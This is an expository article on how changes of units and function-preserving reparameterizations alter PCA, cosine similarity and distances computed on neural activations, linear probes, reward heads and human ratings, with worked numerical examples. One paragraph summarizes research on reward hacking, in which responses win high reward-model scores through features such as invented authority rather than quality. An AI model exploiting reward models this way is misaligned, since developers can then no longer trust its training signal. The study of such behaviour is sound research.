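# How rescaling features changes the analysis of activations, reward models and human feedback

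## Activations, features and the units they are measured in

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. In a large language model, such a list may hold several thousand numbers for each word or word fragment, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. To find out what a model has learned, researchers therefore study the lists with ordinary statistical tools, mainly principal component analysis, cosine similarity and distance. They use the same tools on reward models, which score other models' answers, and on people's ratings of those answers.

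Statisticians made these tools for measurements, which have units. Changing the unit from millimetres to centimetres doesn't change the tooth being measured, but all three tools can give a different answer if only one column of a dataset is converted. The physicist David MacKay dismissed principal component analysis for this reason as "a dimensionally invalid method". In *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) quote the remark with sympathy but also call it misleading, because the method does the right thing if every column has the same unit. It is harder to say whether the numbers inside a network have the same unit, or any unit at all.

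### Activations, directions and readout vectors

An activation is the vector h of d numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) stacks the activations for n inputs into a matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Each column is much like a variable in a survey, with one value for each case. In a transformer, the usual design of language models, most of this work concerns the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. There is one such vector for each token (a word or word fragment).

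A direction is a vector that stands for a change in activations. The usual recipe takes two groups of inputs, say harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = m₊ − m₋

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction of this kind. They had three open models play about 275 characters, such as an editor and a ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's responses to get a role vector. They then subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the model's mean activation during its default behaviour. Adding a multiple of the result to the residual stream changes how readily the model takes on another character.

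A readout vector w turns an activation into a score by a weighted sum:

s = wᵀh = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Readout vectors often come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a logistic regression, whose weights come from optimizing the classification of individual activations and not from the two group averages alone. The model also has its own readout vectors, which are the rows of its unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary and turns the last activation into a score for each token.

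Directions and readout vectors are both lists of d numbers, but they have different units, and rescaling a feature changes their entries in opposite ways. Suppose a formula predicts a rating from the length of an answer at 0.02 points per word, so that 300 words contribute 6 points. A change in length is measured in words, while the weight is measured in points per word. Measuring length in hundreds of words instead changes the 300 to 3 and the weight to 2, so the contribution is still 6. Mathematicians keep such objects in separate spaces, the primal space for vectors and the dual space for linear functions of them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) places the difference of means in the primal space and the weights of a logistic regression in the dual.

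Much of the literature is less strict. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a token's row of the unembedding matrix, w, as the direction in the residual stream that promotes that token. Adding w to an activation raises the token's score by wᵀw, but adding any other vector u for which wᵀu is positive also raises it. To single out w among these vectors, we must first decide how to compare the size of a step in one coordinate with the size of a step in another.

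### Reward models and feedback features

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of responses labelled with which one people preferred, then use its rewards to train a language model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the standard construction, in which a language model's last activation h goes into a reward head, typically a single linear layer. In that case the reward head is a readout vector w, and the reward is r = wᵀh.

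In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) study reward hacking, in which a response earns a high score through some feature other than its quality, such as an invented authority. For each such pattern, they find a direction by averaging the shift in the last activation from sound responses to the hacked responses that the model scored higher. They then subtract from the readout vector w its component along these directions. With units attached, this step subtracts a vector measured like an activation from one measured in reward per unit of activation. The step is natural if the two kinds of vector share a space and a scale.

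Feedback features are numbers that describe a response or somebody's judgement of it. In the PRISM dataset, participants rated several models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses this dataset and computes twelve further features from the text of each answer, including the logarithm of the word count, the amount of list and heading formatting, and the frequency of phrases typical of refusals. Other researchers measure the same things in different units. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) counts length in tokens, sentences and distinct lemmas (dictionary forms of words). In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), annotators judged helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on five-point scales, and its successor *HelpSteer2* (2024) records the five points as 0 to 4. An analyst can list such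 features for each response, and the list will look just like an activation. Villar and her colleagues would not call it a vector, because they reserve that word for lists that can be described equally well using rotated axes and whose entries all have the same unit.

### Four tools

Let h₁, …, hₙ be activations, or lists of features, with mean m. Their covariance is the matrix

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (hᵢ − m)(hᵢ − m)ᵀ

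The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row j and column k is positive when coordinates j and k tend to be above their means together. Analysts use the matrix to see which coordinates vary most and which vary together. The unit of each entry is the product of the units of its two coordinates, such as words times rating points.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the vector a of length 1 (that is, with aᵀa = 1) along which the data vary most, which means making aᵀCa as large as possible. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain, the solution is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix:

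Ca = λa

The number λ is the variance along a. The first component has the largest λ, the second, at right angles to the first, has the next largest, and so on. Component k accounts for the share λₖ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the total variance. Analysts use PCA to replace thousands of coordinates with a few axes, which they name by looking at the cases at either end. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), a PCA was run on 171 vectors for emotion words from one of Google's Gemma models, and the first three components account for 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 per cent of the variance. The first has cheerful and happy at one end and terrified and miserable at the other, so it can be read as pleasantness. The second runs from outraged and playful to serene and depressed, and can be read as arousal.

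Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ = √(uᵀu)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Analysts use it to judge whether two directions, or the activations of two inputs, represent similar things. For example, Lu and her colleagues base part of their argument on the cosine similarity between the Assistant Axis and the first principal component of the role vectors, which is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

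The Euclidean distance between two vectors is

‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²)

and analysts use it to find the nearest neighbours of an input and to sort inputs into clusters.

PCA, cosine similarity and distance all use sums of products or squares over all coordinates. In PCA, such a sum appears in the condition aᵀa = 1. If coordinate 1 is in years and coordinate 2 is a proportion, adding their squares gives a total that has no sensible unit and mostly reflects the years. *Principal component analysis* (Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this mix of units, with life expectancy alongside survey answers between 0 and 1 for 149 countries. The more general inner product uᵀGv includes a matrix G, called the metric, which sets how much each coordinate counts and how pairs of coordinates interact. The usual formulas implicitly set G to the identity matrix,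 so a one-unit step counts equally in every coordinate.

### What a unit is

A measured feature has a declared unit. Word counts are on what the psychologist Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), called a ratio scale, where zero means none and the values can be rescaled only by multiplying them all by a constant, as in going from words to hundreds of words. Words and tokens are two different features rather than two units of one feature, because the number of tokens per word varies from text to text. Analysts often replace the declared unit with one taken from the data. When Chen and colleagues report that a standard deviation of length goes with 5.56 more rating points, their unit of length is the standard deviation, which would be a larger number of words in a dataset where answers varied more in length.

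The unit of a rating scale is a convention. Helpfulness can be rated from 0 to 4 or from 1 to 100, and the steps may or may not be equally large. If they are, the scale is what Stevens called an interval scale, and x can be replaced by ax + b with a positive a, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If only the order of the ratings is meaningful, the scale is ordinal, and any increasing function can be applied to it. Stevens thought that most scales widely used by psychologists were ordinal and that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with them, though he granted such statistics a "pragmatic sanction" because they often led to fruitful results. The same compromise appears in work on reward models. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* calls the PRISM rating ordinal but subtracts one rating from another to get a margin of preference, which makes sense only if the step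 from 20 to 30 is as large as the step from 80 to 90.

A hidden coordinate, one entry of an activation, has no unit, because no one has defined what a value of 1 in coordinate 407 means. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why, in theory, the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Everything that reads from or writes to the stream does so through a matrix, so one could transform the stream, change the matrices to match and compute the same function in completely different coordinates. In practice, certain coordinates of large transformers hold values up to 20 times those of any other. The paper tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm, Adam, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately. A coordinate's values can therefore reflect how the model was trained even though the coordinate has no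 unit. The lack of units also makes Villar and colleagues' answer to MacKay less reassuring. One may say that all hidden coordinates share a unit, since none has a declared one, but that is a decision to treat a step of 1 in each of them as equal.

### Four classes of transformation

Changes of units or coordinates fall into four classes, which differ in how much they preserve. A quantity is invariant under a class if no transformation in the class changes it.

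| Class | What happens to h | Some things that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| One common scale factor | h becomes ch, with c > 0 | Angles; ratios of distances; each component's share of variance |
| Rescaling: a separate factor for each coordinate | h becomes Dh, with D diagonal and no zero on the diagonal | Correlations between coordinates, up to sign |
| Rotation (reflections included) | h becomes Qh, with QᵀQ = I | Lengths, distances and angles; variances along the components |
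| Any invertible linear map | h becomes Ah, with A invertible | Which vectors are weighted sums of which others; whether a plane can separate two groups |

Invariance under a common factor means that a result does not depend on the one unit shared by all features, such as millimetres for every length in a table. Invariance under rescaling is stronger, because the result stays the same even when each feature's unit changes separately. Invariance under rotation means that the result does not depend on which perpendicular axes one uses, provided that all of them share a scale. Invariance under all invertible linear maps means that the result depends on neither units nor axes. Some results are themselves vectors and have to move along with the data. For example, rotating every activation also rotates the principal components, which does not count as a change of result.

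The classes overlap. Multiplying every coordinate by the same factor is a special case of rescaling, and rescalings and rotations are both invertible linear maps. Every invertible linear map is equivalent to a rotation, then a rescaling, then another rotation, so a quantity unchanged by all rotations and all rescalings is unchanged by every map in the last row. Klabunde and colleagues' survey lists most of these classes, along with reorderings and shifts of the coordinates. It has no separate class for rescalings with one factor per coordinate, which include changes of units.

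A similarity measure can become less useful when it ignores more transformations. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute about this among researchers who compare networks. Maithra Raghu and colleagues wanted measures that ignore every invertible linear map, because the next linear layer could undo any such map without changing the network's behaviour. Simon Kornblith and colleagues objected that such maps affect training, and that when a layer has more coordinates than there are inputs, these measures cannot distinguish between full-rank activation matrices. They argued for measures that ignore rotations instead.

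Interpreting an analysis requires knowing which transformations leave the object of study unchanged. For measured features, a change of units is one such transformation, and no experiment is needed to show this. Villar and colleagues call it a passive symmetry, because the investigator chose the units and a correct description cannot depend on that choice. The counterpart for a network is a function-preserving transformation, which changes the internal coordinates or the weights but leaves every output the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, separates properties of the function a model computes from properties of the coordinates used to describe it. Two directions may be nearly perpendicular in one version of a network and nearly parallel in another that gives the same answer to every prompt. A conclusion drawn from such an angle, or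 from a principal component or a distance, may therefore describe the choice of coordinates rather than the model or the data.

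## How PCA, cosine similarity and distances respond to rescaling

Multiply every activation, or every list of features, by the same invertible matrix D. The inner product of two vectors u and v then becomes

(Du)ᵀ(Dv) = uᵀDᵀDv = uᵀGv, with G = DᵀD

Changing coordinates and then using the ordinary formulas therefore gives the same results as keeping the old coordinates and using the metric G. Cain derives this formula and treats whitening as one choice of G. If D rescales the coordinates by factors s₁, s₂ and so on, the diagonal entries of G are s₁², s₂² and so on, so a tenfold change of unit changes a coordinate's weight a hundredfold. If D is a rotation, G is the identity.

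In the old coordinates, the new cosine and distance are

cos_G(u, v) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv))

dist_G(u, v) = √((u − v)ᵀG(u − v))

Rescaling all features by the same factor doesn't change any point's nearest neighbours, but rescaling them by different factors can, and it can also change cosine similarities and the ratios between distances.

### Three answers in three units

Suppose an analyst describes answers to a prompt by their length in hundreds of tokens and their rating in points, both measured from the mean. Answer A is (1, 2), that is, 100 tokens longer than average and rated 2 points higher. Answer B is (2, 1) and answer C is (−1, 2). Each of these vectors has length √5, so

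cos(A, B) = (2 + 2)/5 = 0.80 and cos(A, C) = (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.60

The distances from A are √2 = 1.41 to B and 2 to C. By both measures, B is A's nearest neighbour.

With length in thousands of tokens, the same answers are A = (0.1, 2), B = (0.2, 1) and C = (−0.1, 2). The cosine similarity is 2.02/√(4.01 × 1.04) = 0.989 for A and B, and 3.99/4.01 = 0.995 for A and C. The distance is √1.01 = 1.005 from A to B, and 0.2 from A to C. C is now A's nearest neighbour by both measures.

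| Unit of length | cos(A, B) | cos(A, C) | Distance A to B | Distance A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.9999 | −0.999 | 100.005 | 200 | B |
| 100 tokens | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 2 | B |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.989 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.2 | C |

When length is measured in a small unit, its values are large and it dominates the comparison. A is then closer to B, since both are longer than average and C is shorter. With a large unit, the rating dominates, and A is closer to C because their ratings are identical. As the unit grows, the cosine between A and C rises from almost −1 to almost 1, though the answers themselves haven't changed. A's nearest neighbour switches from B to C at a unit of about 166 tokens by cosine and about 173 by distance, so at 170 tokens it is C by cosine but still B by distance.

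Some coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest, so they can dominate a comparison, as length does when it is measured in single tokens. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares the safety directions of a base model with those of a successor. For one model, the cosine on raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across different splits of the data because the large coordinates dominated it. The paper declines to interpret these figures. For its main comparison, it first divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, because dividing each model's activations by its own would have left the two directions in slightly different units.

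### Principal components

PCA depends on the metric too. Under the map D, the covariance C becomes DCDᵀ, so the first component a′ of the transformed data satisfies DCDᵀa′ = λa′. Writing a′ = Dv expresses this component in the old units, and cancelling D from both sides gives

CGv = λv

Multiplying G by a constant changes λ but not v, whereas unequal factors generally change v as well.

Take length in hundreds of tokens and rating in points, with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1:

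C = [[4, 1], [1, 1]]

The covariance matrix of length and rating, [[4, 1], [1, 1]], has eigenvalues (5 ± √13)/2, or 4.303 and 0.697. The first component accounts for 4.303/5 = 86 per cent of the variance and has weights of 0.96 on length and 0.29 on rating. Dividing length by 10 changes the matrix to [[0.04, 0.1], [0.1, 1]], whose eigenvalues are 1.010 and 0.030. The first component now accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, with weights of 0.10 on length and 0.99 on rating. An analyst who names components after their largest weights would call the first one "length" before rescaling and "rating" after it.

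A common remedy is to standardize the features, which turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix. Here the correlation is 1/√(4 × 1) = 0.5, and the correlation matrix [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5.

| Data used for PCA | Weights on length and rating | Share of variance | Rating points per extra 100 tokens along the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in hundreds of tokens | 0.96, 0.29 | 86% | 0.30 |
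| Length in thousands of tokens | 0.10, 0.99 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Standardized features | 0.71, 0.71 | 75% | 0.50 |

The last column converts each component back into common units. The three values still differ, so rescaling changes the component itself, not just the labels on its axes. By choosing the unit for length, an analyst can obtain any slope between 0.25 (the slope from regressing rating on length) and 1 (the slope from regressing length on rating).

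Principal components computed from the correlation matrix do not depend on the variables' units, and Jolliffe and Cadima recommend them when each variable could be rescaled separately. They warn that these components are not directly related to those of the covariance matrix, and that more of them are often needed to account for the same share of variance. The choice matters little when the variances are similar. In their example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, all in the same unit, the first two components account for 95.5 per cent of the variance with the covariance matrix and 93.7 per cent with the correlation matrix.

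For any two features with a positive correlation r, the first principal component of the correlation matrix weights them equally and explains (1 + r)/2 of the total variance. The equal weights in the last row of the table are therefore not a finding about length and rating. Standardization removed the dependence on units by treating one standard deviation of length as equivalent to one standard deviation of rating.

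### Directions and readout vectors

The word count and its weight, which changed in opposite ways under a new unit, are a special case of a rule for every invertible linear map D. A difference v between two group means becomes Dv. A readout vector w gives every activation the same score as before only if w′ᵀDh = wᵀh for every h, which requires w′ = D⁻ᵀw, where D⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of D. The change in score that results from a step along v stays the same:

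w′ᵀv′ = wᵀD⁻¹Dv = wᵀv

Suppose a score adds 1 for every hundred tokens and 2 for every rating point. With length in hundreds of tokens, the score's weights are w = (1, 2), and a step along the direction v = (2, 1) raises the score by 4. With length in thousands of tokens, w becomes (10, 2) and v becomes (0.2, 1), and the score still rises by 2 + 2 = 4. But the Euclidean cosine between w and v falls from 4/5 = 0.80 to 4/(√104 × √1.04) = 0.38. With length in single tokens, it is 0.01. The choice of units changes the cosine's size but not its sign, because the numerator is the change in score, which stays the same. A positive cosine therefore means that a step along v raises the score, whatever the units.

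No formula can avoid this without further information. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning readout vectors into directions that is consistent with every invertible linear map is the one that sends them all to zero. A fixed inner product gives a nonzero rule, but that rule is consistent only with rotations or, if the length of the result doesn't matter, with rotations and a common scale factor. They find that researchers still compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine, or add probe weights to activations as if they were directions. Both practices rely on a choice of G that the papers often don't state.

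The data can provide the missing information. Multiplying a readout vector by the covariance gives Cw, which changes in the same way as a direction:

(DCDᵀ)(D⁻ᵀw) = D(Cw)

This is consistent with the theorem because C changes with the coordinates. In the example, Cw = (6, 3) is parallel to v, although w is not.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this conversion, which it credits to Stefan Haufe and colleagues, to probes that separate what it calls recovering states from failed ones. A probe may give weight to a coordinate only because doing so cancels noise in an informative one, so w need not point from one group towards the other. The paper trained each probe five times on different parts of the data and recorded the cosine between the two least similar versions. For the weight vectors, the median was 0.82 in a Llama model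 and 0.84 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.99 for both Cw and the difference of means. However, these are Euclidean cosines, and coordinates with a large spread tend to have large entries in a direction such as Cw and small ones in a readout vector such as w, so the gap may partly reflect scale.

The rule w′ = D⁻ᵀw also assumes that the analyst converts an existing probe. Most probes are fitted with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which depends on the units. Yao and colleagues point out that with this penalty, the fitting procedure is consistent only under rotations. A probe refitted after rescaling can therefore give different scores from the converted one.

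### Comparing two readout vectors

The Euclidean cosine between two readout vectors w₁ and w₂ is no more stable, since their inner product becomes w₁ᵀG⁻¹w₂ after the map. But each of them assigns a score to every activation in a dataset, and these scores do not change. Their covariance is w₁ᵀCw₂, so their correlation is

corr = w₁ᵀCw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀCw₁) √(w₂ᵀCw₂))

Replacing C by DCDᵀ and each w by D⁻ᵀw leaves all three products unchanged. The formula looks like a cosine with C as the metric, and it is invariant under every invertible linear map. The ordinary correlation between two features is the special case where each readout vector selects a single coordinate.

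The cosine between two weight vectors can differ widely from the correlation of their scores. The vectors w₁ = (1, 2) and w₂ = (2, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. With the covariance from above, though, their scores have a correlation of 9/√(12 × 13) = 0.72. Although w₂ penalizes rating, both scores reward length, which varies more than rating. Measuring length in thousands of tokens raises the cosine to 0.97 but leaves the correlation at 0.72.

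*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests this measure, which it calls the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, on truthfulness probes in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained probes on several kinds of statement, including empirical, logical and fictional ones, and tested each probe on the other kinds. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A change of coordinates doesn't affect the AUROC as long as the probe is changed to match, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For each pair of datasets, they computed the ordinary and Mahalanobis cosines between the probe and a second probe trained on the target data. A straight line fitted to the ordinary cosines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in AUROC, and one fitted to the Mahalanobis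 cosines accounted for 98 per cent. Most of the ordinary cosines were near zero, even where probes transferred almost perfectly. The activations varied along fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and the rest contributed mostly noise to the ordinary cosine.

A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), tested three models and 24 datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine achieved at least 93 per cent in every condition, while the ordinary cosine fell as low as 6 per cent. The paper also derives why the relation between the Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC is nearly a straight line. Both are S-shaped functions of the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target data, and the two curves almost cancel out. The derivation makes the result less surprising, because when the target classes are very well separated, as they were here,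 the formula reduces to the correlation between the probe's scores and the true labels, which ought to track the AUROC. The method needs labelled target data to train the second probe, and it works less well (79 per cent) if that probe is a simple difference of means, a direction used as a readout vector.

Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix doesn't change a language model's probabilities, and using the correlation doesn't remove this freedom. The shift adds the same amount to every token score, which the softmax function ignores when it turns the scores into probabilities. It can change the cosines between rows, however. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, gives an example with the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to both rows makes it −1, and adding (−1.25, −0.25) makes it 1.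 Centering the rows removes this freedom, but one still can't tell from the cosines which labels the model can rate as equally likely. In a centered example with five labels, two with a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for first place, while two with a cosine of about −0.6 can. The ranking of two labels depends on the difference between their rows, which a common shift doesn't change. Nielsen and Grivas, in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, show that one needs the cosines between all such differences to know which rankings a model can produce.

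### When training leaves the scale open

So far, the analyst has chosen the units. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes models whose training objective does not determine the units. The models recommend items, such as films, from a table X with one row per user and one column per item. They approximate X by XMNᵀ, where M and N each have one row per item and k columns. The rows of XM are the user vectors, the rows of N are the item vectors, and the inner product of a user vector and an item vector is the predicted interest. Practitioners often then compare two items by the cosine between their vectors, although training does not use this cosine.

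Training usually includes a penalty on large values, and there are two common forms:

1. ‖X − XMNᵀ‖² + λ‖MNᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XMNᵀ‖² + λ(‖XM‖² + ‖N‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first objective depends on M and N only through the product MNᵀ. Replacing M by MD and N by ND⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, leaves this product and every prediction unchanged but can change the cosines between items. More generally, replacing M by MA and N by N(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix A, including rotations.

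The second objective penalizes user and item vectors separately, which removes the free rescaling. If a column of XM has a sum of squares p and the matching column of N has q, multiplying the first column by s and dividing the second by s changes their joint penalty to s²p + q/s². This is smallest at a single positive value of s, where the two terms are equal. Only rotations remain free, and they do not affect cosines. The cosines are therefore unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they measure similarity well. They also cite earlier experiments in which the first objective gave better predictions on new data, so a developer may have good reason to prefer it even though it leaves the scale free.

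The effect of choosing D is clearest when k equals the number of items. One choice makes the cosine between any two different items 0, so each item is similar only to itself. Another gives the same predictions, but different items do resemble each other, and the cosines between users equal those between the rows of the raw table.

The paper also reports a simulation with smaller k, in which models with k = 50 were trained on data from 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Plots of the item cosines looked very different under three choices of D for the first objective, and different again for the second, although none of the choices was extreme. The paper gives no score for how well each plot recovers the clusters. It also applies the three rescalings to a known solution, which shows what the objective allows but not how much the scale would vary between actual training runs. As remedies,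 the paper suggests training with cosines from the start, standardizing the data beforehand, or comparing users by their rows in the reconstructed table XMNᵀ, which doesn't depend on D.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the algebra is right but the training objective is to blame, not the cosine. Bouhsine recommends requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training, as many image and sentence models do. Normalizing the vectors afterwards does not help, because the arbitrary D has already changed their angles. This is sound advice for most models, but Bouhsine's proof that the constraint rules out every D omits the case where a stretch along one axis offsets a squeeze along another. For example, if four items are at (±0.707, ±0.707), multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 moves them to (±0.866, ±0.5). All four vectors still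 have length 1, but the cosine between the two items on the right rises from 0 to 0.5. No such rescaling exists when there are many items in general position. The constraint also changes the model, since an item can no longer get higher scores by having a longer vector.

Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test any. Some evidence suggests that training constrains scale more than the algebra does. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that linear maps affect training because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. When they trained two image classifiers from different random starting points, the first two principal components of the same layer looked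 similar in both. Yao and colleagues agree that the angles inside a trained network are facts about that network, but they argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from an angle must first show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

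## Which changes of scale a trained network permits

The next layer could undo any invertible linear map of a hidden layer's activation, but the map and its inverse are extra multiplications that the network's architecture may not include. A stricter condition is that the existing weights can absorb these multiplications, so that only the values of the weights change. The maps that meet this condition depend on what lies between the weights, which can be a nonlinear function, a normalization step or nothing.

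### ReLU neurons

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and acts on each neuron, or hidden coordinate, separately. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z), and so

u ReLU(vx + b) = (u/λ) ReLU(λvx + λb)

As Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval explain in *Path-conditioned training* (2026), multiplying the incoming weights of any neuron in a ReLU network of any depth by a positive factor λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's output unchanged. A negative factor doesn't work, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). A rotation doesn't work either, because the ReLU of a mixture of two neurons is not the same mixture of their ReLUs. The permitted maps are therefore rescalings by positive factors and reorderings of the neurons.

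Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) for one input and (1, 3) for another, and the output is twice the first neuron plus the second. The outputs are 7 and 5, and the cosine similarity between the activations is 0.60. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the activations to (30, 1) and (10, 3). Their cosine similarity rises to 0.97, but the outputs are still 7 and 5.

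Many current language models use SwiGLU instead of ReLU. Each hidden channel is then the product of a gate and an "up" value, and a "down" matrix multiplies the result. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that multiplying a channel's up weights by c and dividing its down weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged if the gate stays the same. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for compressing language models, rotates other parts of the network, but rotating these channels is still ruled out because the weights cannot fully absorb the rotation.

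### The residual stream

In the residual stream, no nonlinear function acts on single coordinates, but a normalization step comes before each matrix that reads from the stream. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides an activation by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(h) = √d h / ‖h‖

A rotation Q leaves ‖h‖ unchanged, so RMSNorm(Qh) = Q RMSNorm(h). *ARO* (2026) concludes that one can rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream without changing the network's function. All layers need the same rotation because each adds its output to the same stream.

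In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and this does not commute with rotations. However, multiplying by the gains γ and then by a matrix W is the same as multiplying by W diag(γ), so one can absorb the gains into the matrices that read from the stream and set every gain to 1. Any rotation is then possible. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay in place, the only permitted rotations are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs, provided that no two coordinates have equal gains in every layer. Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

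RMSNorm also cancels any common positive factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. No other linear map is possible, because it would change the lengths of different activations in different proportions, and the next matrix, which is the same for every input, could not undo that.

LayerNorm, the older alternative, first subtracts from each activation the mean of its own coordinates, which removes the component along the all-ones vector **1** = (1, …, 1). *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) therefore admits only rotations with R**1** = **1**. The paper uses these classes of permitted changes to test a method for counting components. Sweeney notes that flipping every sign at once is also harmless. But flipping the signs of individual coordinates at random in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed its token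 scores by as much as 105.8, whereas permitted changes in seven models altered scores by no more than about 0.0001.

LayerNorm discards the component along **1**, so it also permits stretching or shrinking that component by any factor, even though this is not a rotation. The activations (6, 4, 5, 5) and (4, 6, 5, 5) have a cosine of 0.96, but they point in opposite directions once LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 5 from each. Rescaling the discarded component can move their cosine before LayerNorm anywhere between −1 and 1.

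The exact symmetries of an RMSNorm residual stream can rotate or reflect its axes but must keep the same scale on all of them, so they preserve Euclidean cosines, even between vectors from different layers. In a LayerNorm stream, cosines are preserved if the analyst first subtracts each vector's own mean. Cosines over ReLU neurons are not preserved, because the ReLU fixes the axes but lets each one be rescaled separately.

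The changes of scale a network permits depend on where the analyst reads the residual stream. After a normalization's gains, each coordinate can be rescaled separately, because dividing its gain by s and multiplying the matching column of every matrix applied to it by s leaves the network's output unchanged. The final normalization also has gains, so the cosine between two rows of the unembedding matrix depends on whether those gains have been absorbed into the matrix. The same is true of the cosine between a direction and a reward head if both belong to the activation after the gains.

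### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K x from each token's normalized activation x, and the score of token i for token j is, up to a constant,

qᵢᵀkⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

Only the product of the two matrices matters. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, writes the resulting freedom as

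W_Q → M⁻ᵀ W_Q, W_K → M W_K

for any invertible M. The head then averages the tokens' values W_V x, using weights based on the scores, and passes the average through an output matrix W_O. Here too only the product matters, so W_V can become S⁻¹W_V if W_O becomes W_O S. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that for standard attention these maps and reorderings of the heads are the only ones, as long as the matrices have full rank and the heads meet a further technical condition. Where several query heads share one key and value head, as in many recent models, they must also share the maps.

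Rotary position encoding (RoPE) narrows the choice of M. It divides a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. M preserves the scores at every distance between tokens only if it commutes with all these rotations. According to Bento, this leaves one rotation and one positive factor per pair. In a head with 128 coordinates, M has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. RoPE does not act on values, so the value-output maps remain as free as before, as Wang and Wang also find. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, older sinusoidal encodings, which are added to the activations before attention, restrict neither the query-key maps nor the value-output maps.

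Query-key normalization restricts the maps further. In the form that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives, each query becomes

q̂ = γ_q ⊙ √d_h q / ‖q‖

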